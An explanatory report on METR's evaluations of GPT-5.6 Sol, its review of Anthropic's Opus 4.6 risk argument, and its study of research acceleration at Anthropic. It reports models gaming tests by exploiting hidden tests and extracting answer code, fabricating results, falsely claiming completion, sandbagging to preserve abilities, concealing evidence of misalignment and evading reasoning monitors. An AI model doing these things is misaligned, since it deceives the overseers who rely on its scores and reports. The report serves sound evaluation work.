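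## METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The model cheated so often that METR had trouble deciding what counted as success. From the same runs, METR estimated a time horizon of 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the cheating.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the measure in early 2025. To calculate it, METR assembles software and research tasks, works out how long skilled people take to finish them, and has a model attempt each task several times. The set METR later used on Sol, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), has 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person an estimated eight hours or more.

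METR then fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, p is the model's chance of completing it, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the task length at which p is one half, because the two logarithms cancel when t equals h.

Suppose h is 11.3 hours and b has an illustrative value of 0.7. To find the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, set p to 0.8. The term b(log₂ h − log₂ t) must then equal ln(0.8/0.2), which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the task has to be 1.98 halvings shorter than 11.3 hours:

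t = 11.3 / 2^1.98 ≈ 2.9 hours

The real gap can be much wider. The Decoder reported that METR first put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. These figures imply a slope of about 0.4.

A horizon of 11.3 hours refers to the time a person would need for a task, and the model may finish much sooner. It applies only to tasks like those in METR's set, so it doesn't mean the model can replace an employee for a long day.

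METR calculates its 95% intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and runs, and refitting the curve each time. Its revised estimate for Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is hard to pin down for strong models because few tasks are long enough for them to fail. The intervals also leave out errors in the estimated task times. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. If those estimates were double the true times, the measured horizon of a model that starts failing at that length would be nearly double its true value.

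### METR's access and the cheating it found

METR had API access to the final checkpoint of Sol and to a "railfree" version without safeguards. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the unedited reasoning the model writes before it answers. OpenAI supplied a setup guide for its Codex harness, along with updated answers to a questionnaire from an earlier METR risk study. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

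METR defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct harness, a simple loop of reasoning and acting, but did not publish the rate.

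METR believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Clearer instructions might therefore have reduced the cheating and made the result more usable. But METR's setup wasn't the whole cause, as OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its system card, quoted by R&D World.

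### Three estimates from one set of runs

The table gives METR's three estimates. The last two columns show what each estimate would mean for short and long tasks, calculated from the curve above with b fixed at 0.7.

| How METR counted cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval | Implied success on 2-hour tasks | Implied success on 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 85% | 41% |
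| Not at all (runs dropped) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 97% | 82% |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not published | Over 99% | Over 94% |

Dropping the disputed runs removes the most important evidence, so it isn't a neutral choice. The highest horizon is at least 24 times the lowest, yet the two predict fairly similar results on two-hour tasks. Only long tasks clearly distinguish them, and after METR dropped the cheating runs, it had no data for several of its informative long tasks.

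If a model cheats on all six attempts at a 16-hour task, the standard rule counts no successes, the lenient rule counts six, and dropping the runs removes the task from the data. Without such tasks, the curve's halfway point depends mostly on tasks that the model nearly always solves, and a wide range of long horizons fits those equally well. The top of METR's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

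Dropping the runs in which a model cheated can also bias the estimate upwards. If the model cheats mainly when it can't find an honest solution, the remaining runs are the ones it found easier. Counting cheating as failure biases the estimate downwards, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly. Even so, 11.3 hours isn't a safe lower bound, since any cheating METR missed still counts as success.

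The right rule depends on the question. A company that wants to leave the model working unsupervised should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes only by reading the tests is useless. The choice is harder for a panel that wants to know what the model could do under better instructions, because testers can't tell from a cheating run whether the model could have solved the task honestly. They can close the loophole and run the task again, but that takes time. METR had already removed or rewritten some easily exploited tasks when it revised its task set in January.

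METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest was far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The middle estimate's interval was very wide, with an upper end almost 900 times the lower end. By comparison, in November 2025 METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, a factor of less than five. The lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out, but that ranking depends on which runs METR classed as cheating and how it counted them.

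### Why METR still placed Sol below Critical

METR concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together led it to believe that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

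This conclusion needs less evidence than a precise time horizon would, because METR only had to rule out a very large jump. GPT-5.5, released two months earlier, had not even reached the High threshold, which OpenAI equates with a capable mid-career research engineer. In OpenAI's tests, it scored about 50% on 41 real bugs from the company's experiments, and no higher than an older model's 5.8% on 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day.

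However, the trend couldn't show whether Sol was an unusual leap. That required measuring Sol itself, and METR's measurement was compatible with anything from five hours to several years. The usable evidence about Sol in particular therefore came largely from OpenAI, the company METR was supposed to be checking. METR did not publish the scores, so outsiders can't judge how well they support the conclusion. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Its conclusion also gave OpenAI no reason to add safeguards or delay the release.

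The openness of Sol's misbehavior somewhat reassured METR. OpenAI had shared incidents it found while monitoring internal use, including attempts by the model to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment. METR reasoned that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. But METR added that a future model with fewer visible faults could be more worrying, because training might have taught it to avoid detection. METR thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out.

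METR has also had to rely on developers for reasons other than cheating. Earlier in June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to get a quick upper bound on the model's ability. METR couldn't set that bound because Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before. It judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It also thought Mythos 5 was roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of additional evidence from Anthropic.

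### GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5.5

A measurement can still be useful when a model cheats a moderate amount. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at about 13 hours, according to OpenAI, but human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting the tests. Without credit for those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. Both estimates were short enough for METR's tasks to measure.

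Under METR's standard rule, the horizon rose from about six hours for GPT-5.4 to 11.3 hours for Sol, a little less than double. With cheating counted as success, it rose from about 13 hours to more than 270, a factor of over 20. Much of that larger increase came from more cheating, so the unreviewed scores alone would have greatly overstated Sol's advance.

METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks instead of its set of 228, with API access for ten business days, and reported the results on September 22. One task was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments. Five tasks are too few to fit a curve to, but they leave testers time to examine each result closely.

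METR also asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It did not set out to verify any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

In the system card published the same day, Anthropic rated Opus 5.5 at or slightly above Claude Mythos 5.1 in AI research ability, and "far from substituting for" its scientists and engineers. Its internal measures did not show that AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Anthropic said the results of external testing were consistent with this, but they offer only limited support because METR had not tried to check the threshold. API access is also a poor way to measure the pace of a company's research, because much of the evidence is inside the company. In November, after a study with much deeper access, METR estimated that AI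 might be roughly doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic.

On November 20, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's task set now includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's staff scored. The staff considered none of them useful, though ratings for newer models such as Opus 5.5 had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year.

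Tasks graded by people are probably harder to cheat on, because a human grader can recognise a worthless answer that an automatic test would accept. But they are slower and more subjective to grade, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on them to remain hard to establish. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original set, so a long time horizon may overstate how useful a model is in ordinary research.

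### Models that underperform on purpose

Cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly, has the opposite effect and is more dangerous when a panel is checking a claim that a model can't do something. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to keep its developers from removing abilities it needed for a long-term goal.

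Apollo ran a similar test on GPT-5.5. It let the model learn that high scores might lead OpenAI to erase the relevant knowledge or block the model's release, then compared the answers with those GPT-5.5 gave without that incentive. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third, where it had a reason to stay below 50%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was the first of its models that Apollo had found not to sandbag on any of these tasks.

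But Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In the third set, 52% of the samples with an incentive to sandbag showed at least moderate signs that the model thought it was in an alignment test, while none of the samples without the incentive did. In some samples, the model called the exercise a sandbagging or deception evaluation. As with Apollo's tests of Opus 4.6, the good result is therefore weak evidence of how the model behaves in tests it doesn't recognise.

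Other experiments show that this kind of awareness can change a model's behaviour. Working with OpenAI on the older model o3, Apollo edited the model's reasoning and measured how often it took covert actions, such as hiding important information from users. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when Apollo removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when it inserted such reasoning. The experiments measured misconduct rather than capability scores, so they don't show that awareness makes models sandbag, but the effect on behaviour still makes a finding of no sandbagging less convincing.

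Evaluators who read a model's reasoning can miss its awareness of being tested if the model doesn't state it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's study of Claude Mythos Preview, which found stated awareness in 0.8% of cases and unstated awareness in 6.5%. Anthropic detected the unstated awareness by examining the model's internal activity. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the same access, along with any tools a developer uses to suppress this awareness.

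A drop in how often a model mentions being tested is hard to interpret for the same reason. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page reports no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. Sol mentioned being tested less often, but Forkast quotes Apollo's caution that this might mean only that its awareness was less visible. Forkast itself infers from the fact that Sol reasoned about its grading more often than its predecessor at the same level of effort that Sol had learned to keep its awareness internal. This evidence doesn't establish concealment, since the testers could read the reasoning.

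In about 70% of samples from one sandbagging test, Sol tried to work out what the testers were measuring and got it wrong. A model that acts on a wrong guess can score well or badly for reasons largely unrelated to its ability.

Newer models have not made this easier. According to passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports that the model showed more signs of knowing it was in a test and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The second finding is more troubling for outside evaluators, who rely on written reasoning to detect sandbagging when they can't inspect the model's internals. OpenAI had already revised its system card for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, to explain that not observing failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

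### Refusals, contamination and broken tasks

OpenAI also asks evaluators to check for three faults more ordinary than cheating. One is refusals, which can look like inability, so a report should state how many samples they affected. When CAISI tested GPT-5.5 on hacking, it switched to a version with reduced refusals whenever the launch version declined to help.

Contamination usually raises scores. It occurs when the tasks, the answers or close variants appeared in the model's training data, or when the model can find them online during the test. OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks and checking whether the model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. Reading the model's reasoning may also help detect contamination, for example if the model cites a file it has not yet opened.

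Broken tasks can distort a score in either direction. A missing file or wrong answer key makes a good solution fail, while a code history that contains the official fix gives the answer away. In January, METR removed 15 tasks, changed 53 and added 73. The tasks it removed or changed generally had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or were easy to exploit. Together with new testing software and random variation between runs, these changes raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

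Faults in long tasks matter most for the strongest models. Suppose all 31 of METR's long tasks took 16 hours and three of them were impossible. A perfect model would solve 28, or 90%. On the illustrative curve with a slope of 0.7, the impossible tasks would cap any model's estimated horizon at about 146 hours.

An impossible task can also lead a model to cheat, because there is no honest way to succeed. Apollo deliberately tests models with an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 lied about having finished it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4.

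## METR's review of Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research

Besides testing models, METR reviews developers' arguments about them. In spring 2026 it examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

### Anthropic's argument

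Anthropic made the claim in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, a few weeks after Opus 4.6 came out. The report was the first under a rewritten version of the company's safety policy, and it covers all of Anthropic's models and four kinds of catastrophic risk, including automated research and development. Anthropic worries that very fast progress could upset the balance of power within and between countries, and that models with dangerous goals could exploit technology they had helped to invent. Automating AI research itself could also speed up progress enough to make many other risks worse.

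The argument that Opus 4.6 posed little risk of this kind has three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research and is not very close to doing so.
2. AI research is the field Anthropic understands best, so it can serve as an early proxy for other fields, such as energy, robotics and cyberwarfare.
3. A model that can't fully automate research in these fields poses a very low risk of catastrophe by this route.

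To support the first step, Anthropic compared the model with an entry-level researcher, which it calls an L4. When the model was released, Anthropic's policy had a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crosses when it can fully automate the work of a remote L4. Anthropic had built tests that an L4-level model ought to pass, so a failure would be good evidence that a model was below the threshold, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them. The table gives examples from the system card and a software test that Anthropic had set for a lower threshold.

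| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing 45 hard software bugs (the lower threshold) | 22.5 solved on average | 21.24 |
| Speeding up low-level AI code | 100 times faster | 190 times (best run); 427 times with an experimental harness |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language | 90% of the complex tests | 65.8% |
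| Small research tasks like those Anthropic's staff do | 0.60 | 0.61 |

When a model passes these tests, they can no longer rule out that it could replace a researcher, but they don't prove that it could, since most of the tasks are short and have clear measures of success. Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. They were asked whether improvements to the model's harness and tools had a more than 50% chance of making it a drop-in replacement for an L4 within three months.

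Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought so. Staff said the model couldn't manage a week-long, ambiguous task by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. They estimated that it had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%.

When it released the model, Anthropic described its case in the system card as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and said it was unclear how far the model was from the threshold. As further evidence that the model could not automate research, the system card reports that it had failed many real research tasks at Anthropic that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

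### What sixteen answers can show

METR's most damaging objection to the survey is also the simplest. The lowest probability anyone could choose was "below 50%".

Suppose all 16 staff thought there was a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a replacement for an L4 within three months. All of them would choose "below 50%", and Anthropic would report that nobody thought the model met the threshold. Now suppose that all 16 thought the chance was 45%. They would choose the same answer, and Anthropic would publish the same sentence. The result is certain in both cases, so the ratio that measures how far it favours one over the other is

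P(16 answers of "below 50%" | all believe 1%) / P(16 answers of "below 50%" | all believe 45%) = 1 / 1 = 1

A reader who thought the two cases equally likely before seeing the survey should still think so afterwards. But the risk might justifiably be called very low if the chance is 1%, whereas 45% is close to even.

Asking more people the same question would not fix this, because a thousand answers of "below 50%" would also fit both beliefs. Multiplying the answers together to get 0.5^16, or about one in 65,000, would not be valid either, because the staff were judging the same model and could all be wrong for the same reason. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) recommends adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

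The missing options probably reflect the survey's original purpose. Anthropic designed it to help decide whether the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, and it makes some sense to ask staff whether they think the model more likely than not had done so. The Risk Report then used the same answers to support a much stronger claim, that the risk of catastrophe was very low.

METR also doubted that the staff could estimate such a probability accurately. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had made it sceptical of people's judgements about AI's effect on their own work. It was especially sceptical when people had to guess how much a model they had barely used could improve with better elicitation. In Anthropic's own test of low-level code, for example, the experimental harness more than doubled the best result, and someone who had used only the standard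 harness could easily have missed that gain. Some of the staff's experience was also with earlier checkpoints.

The survey's wording was a smaller problem. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and opened by explaining that the answers would be a main input into ruling in or ruling out ASL-4, the next level of protections in Anthropic's policy. The key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought it reasonable to mention the purpose, but considered it plausible that the title, the opening and the table's label would nudge staff to understate the model's capabilities.

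The sample was also small, which METR treated as a minor weakness. Even if Anthropic had chosen the 16 people at random and none of them thought the model met the threshold, up to 17% of its technical staff could still have thought so (1 − 0.05^(1/16), at 95% confidence). Anthropic instead chose them deliberately, to include infrastructure and maintenance staff as well as the heaviest users of its models. Heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate but, as Anthropic acknowledges, people who seldom use a model are poorly placed to judge it.

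### The five people who first answered differently

The unanimous result was not what the staff had originally written. The system card gives their first answers, and METR's review reveals what happened after Anthropic contacted five of them:

| | Unlikely (below 50%) | Likely with three months of improvements | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
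| After follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic checked because several of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with believing the model could replace a researcher. For example, some thought the model was unlikely to handle week-long tasks even with human help, or that it barely improved their productivity. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

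Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers implied higher risk, so corrections could only lower the apparent risk. If one in five respondents misread the question regardless of how they answered, about two of the 11 who chose "unlikely" would also have misread it, and nobody would have found out. METR also warned that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had applied strong pressure, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges. METR rated the problem as minor, which seems lenient given that the follow-up changed the result from 11 out of 16 to apparent unanimity.

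METR was harsher about how Anthropic counted the person in the last column. This respondent had originally answered on the form that replacement was either likely or already possible, and never directly said that the threshold had not been met. Anthropic told METR that the person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who did not believe that the model met the threshold. METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

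Miscounting one answer out of 16 makes little difference to the risk, but the error matters because the survey was Anthropic's main evidence and no reader of the Risk Report could have detected the mistake. METR found it only because Anthropic shared details of the follow-up.

### From "no full automation" to "very low risk"

A better survey would still have left a gap in the argument, because Opus 4.6 might make AI research much faster even if it certainly couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. METR gives the example of AI systems that do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people choose the research direction.

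Suppose a team spends a fifth of its time deciding what to study and the rest writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If a model did everything but the deciding almost instantly, the team could complete five times as many projects, even though the model couldn't do a researcher's whole job. The real gain would be smaller because experiments need computing time, but it could still be very large.

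Anthropic's own policy covers this possibility, since its recommendations for the industry apply to models that can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The Risk Report concludes that Anthropic's models can do neither, but nearly all its evidence concerns full automation. On acceleration, Anthropic estimated with "low confidence" that progress had been fairly steady over the previous year.

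The survey's productivity figures are inconclusive. Half the respondents thought the model had at least doubled their output, but METR distrusts this kind of self-report. Doubling a researcher's output also would not necessarily double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic (2026) drew this distinction in a policy update on April 2, clarifying that its acceleration threshold refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity.

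METR also wanted Anthropic to justify using AI research as a proxy for every other dangerous field. METR thought the proxy was probably sound, but Anthropic had asserted this without defending it. The proxy could fail in cybersecurity, for example, because a model can often check at once whether an attack has worked, while much of AI research depends on judging which questions are worth pursuing. METR suggested comparing models with human experts in each field, or running randomised trials of uplift. It lacked the expertise to do its own investigation for weapons or cybersecurity.

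### How METR graded the report

METR judges each major claim in three separate ways. For adequacy of information, it considers whether the developer has presented its evidence clearly, without ambiguities it could easily have resolved. For analytical rigour, it considers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is candid about how strong its evidence is. METR then states whether it agrees with the claim, considering evidence from any source.

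| Anthropic's claim (shortened) | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at or very close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
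| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, its Risk Reports must become more comprehensive | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

These grades come from the updated version of the review, in which METR assumed that Anthropic would correct its account of the survey. In the original version, METR had a significant issue with the adequacy of information because of the miscounted answer.

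METR also rates the severity of each objection. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim but leaves the main conclusion standing, and a critical issue is likely to affect that conclusion. The updated review lists four significant issues and three minor ones:

- **Significant:** the missing answers below 50%, the doubtful accuracy of staff estimates, the undefended proxy, and the possibility of acceleration without full automation.
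- **Minor:** the selective follow-up, the survey's framing, and the small sample.

METR found no critical issues, but its severity ratings depend on whether it ends up agreeing with Anthropic's conclusion, and it agreed largely because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR acknowledges that without this evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if Anthropic couldn't supply enough. Based on the original Risk Report alone, it would probably have rejected the conclusion.

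METR relied mainly on two kinds of evidence from outside Anthropic. The first was its own testing, including an estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon. This was close to the 11 hours METR later estimated for GPT-5.6 Sol under its standard rule, and well short of a week's work. The second was public experience with the model. People had used Opus 4.6 for months, and METR knew of no credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also given METR private information, including an analysis of how staff used the model and examples of its mistakes, which METR found helpful but not enough by itself.

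Public experience with the model is good evidence that Anthropic was right, but it could not have justified the release on February 5 because it didn't exist yet. It is also weaker evidence about the acceleration of research inside AI companies, which may not publish what their researchers achieve with a model.

METR had used this way of grading before. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. As Anthropic revised the report, METR's objections fell from six significant and 17 minor issues to three significant and nine minor ones. In March 2026, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR's main concern was that evaluation awareness might have weakened Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour.

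METR agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in all three reviews. In 2025 it also found the report's evidence strong enough to support the conclusion. By March it was relying partly on the weeks Opus 4.6 had already spent in public use without a major incident, and in the review of automated research it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate.

### From the first materials to publication

The review officially began on March 6, four weeks after the model's release, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a confidential supplement to the Risk Report. The supplement contained the survey questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review and some results from monitoring for faster progress. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a list of its disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14.

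On April 27, METR sent two versions of its review. The original assessed the Risk Report as it stood, and the updated version assumed that Anthropic would make two corrections. METR published both on May 8 without redactions, although Anthropic had the right to veto publication. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. Readers can compare the two versions to see which criticisms METR dropped and why, whereas the differences between drafts of the gpt-oss review stayed confidential.

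METR expected Anthropic to make clear that one respondent had never directly answered the main question. It also expected Anthropic to add the word "modest", because the survey had asked what the model could do with modest improvements to its harness and tools. The Risk Report left that word out, which slightly overstated the result, since a respondent could think that modest improvements would not be enough but ambitious ones would.

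It is unclear whether Anthropic made either correction. METR still described them as expected in its May 8 post. Anthropic's public log of policy updates, last updated on May 26, includes no mention of a revised February report. But the log mainly covers the policy itself, so this is only weak evidence that Anthropic left the text unchanged. A changelog in the Risk Report would show whether it made the corrections. Anthropic keeps one for the Opus 4.6 system card, where it recorded a benchmark score changing from 53.1% to 53.0%.

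These corrections would affect only Anthropic's wording. The review came too late to influence the release, and by the time METR published it, Claude Mythos Preview had overtaken Opus 4.6 as Anthropic's most capable model. Neither the Risk Report's argument nor METR's review applied to the newer model.

A decision that Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would also have changed little. The policy in force at the model's release would then have required a certain level of security, which the model already had, and a written case that Anthropic had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Anthropic had already prepared that case because it was unsure about the threshold, and published it on February 10.

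The expected corrections addressed none of the four significant objections in the updated review, so all four remained in dispute. METR asked Anthropic to survey more people in more neutral language and to report how long each had used the model and with what access. It also recommended tracking how efficiently Anthropic's training methods use computing power and how much the company spends on each input to AI research. Such figures might reveal acceleration well before a model could replace a researcher. The need for them had grown by August, when Anthropic was reporting signs of acceleration in automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

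## METR's eleven-week assessment inside Anthropic

On August 12, 2026, METR began looking for signs of acceleration in Anthropic's own records. Most of its earlier tests and reviews had concerned particular models, but this time it examined the company's development work as a whole. It wanted to find out how fast Anthropic was improving its models, including unreleased ones, and how much of that speed came from AI. Most of the evidence on these questions is in training records, internal benchmark scores and what researchers know about their own work.

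### The pilot with four companies

METR had already tried assessing companies instead of models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also shared non-public information about the models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, got its approval to disclose some of the non-public information, and then published a joint report that no company could veto. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents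 lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against security and monitoring.

Any company in the pilot could have withdrawn without public disclosure before approving the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company did so. METR also acknowledges that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement calls. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

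### What METR saw at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team for the new assessment was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic until October 29, and held about 15 interviews with employees. The work spanned 57 weekdays, nearly three times the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice treats as appropriate for most model evaluations. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

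Anthropic gave METR access to an unusual range of records. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and gets a score. METR also saw how much computing power went into training in each domain, benchmark scores for internal models, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI sped up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

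METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information, though METR got more than it had expected. Unlike readers of a system card, METR could question the people who had produced the numbers. But it could not rerun benchmarks on the unreleased models to check the scores, so its conclusions depend on the accuracy of Anthropic's data.

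### From benchmark scores to a rate of progress

A single benchmark is a poor measure of progress over several years, because models go from failing nearly every question to answering nearly all of them correctly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale. METR used AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index.

The explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* identifies the method as item response theory, which estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. In a simple form, a model's expected score p on a benchmark is:

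p = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and k sets how sharply scores rise with ability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability. Suppose one model was tested on an easy and a medium benchmark, and another on the medium one and a hard one. The shared medium benchmark allows both models to be placed on the same scale, although neither was tested on all three. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It has few links to Epoch AI's public data, so its scores aren't directly comparable with public ones.

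To look for acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen moment, the break. The acceleration is the slope after the break divided by the slope before it. The choice of break can change the answer greatly, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found with the figures Anthropic published for Claude Mythos Preview:

| Break placed at the release of | Points per year before | Points per year after | Acceleration |
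|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

Moving the break by ten weeks more than doubled the estimate, because the second line then covered only two months and one large jump.

By October METR had more data, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. It could place each one on the timeline by the date most employees got access. Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The newer internal models made a lasting change look more plausible and raised the estimate to 1.9, up from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card.

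Bot Mutiny gives METR's main estimates. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the same range across methods and the same figure for all developers.

| Analysis | Pace of progress since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
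| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic made progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, or nearly two years' worth in one year. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 excludes 1, which would mean no acceleration, but Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the scale.

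Those assumptions matter because the index has no natural unit. Suppose Anthropic's best model rose from 140 to 150 points in one year and from 150 to 169 in the next, an acceleration of 1.9. The 19-point gain depends on an assumption about how much harder the newest benchmarks are than the old ones. If a different assumption shrinks every distance above 150 by 40%, the gain becomes 11.4 points and the acceleration falls to 1.14. Brinsa reports that changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty produced METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

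Two straight lines are also only one way to describe the data. Epoch AI has fitted several other shapes to capability trends, including a single straight line and an exponential curve. If progress is speeding up smoothly, a single ratio doesn't show that progress in the latest months is faster than the average since the break.

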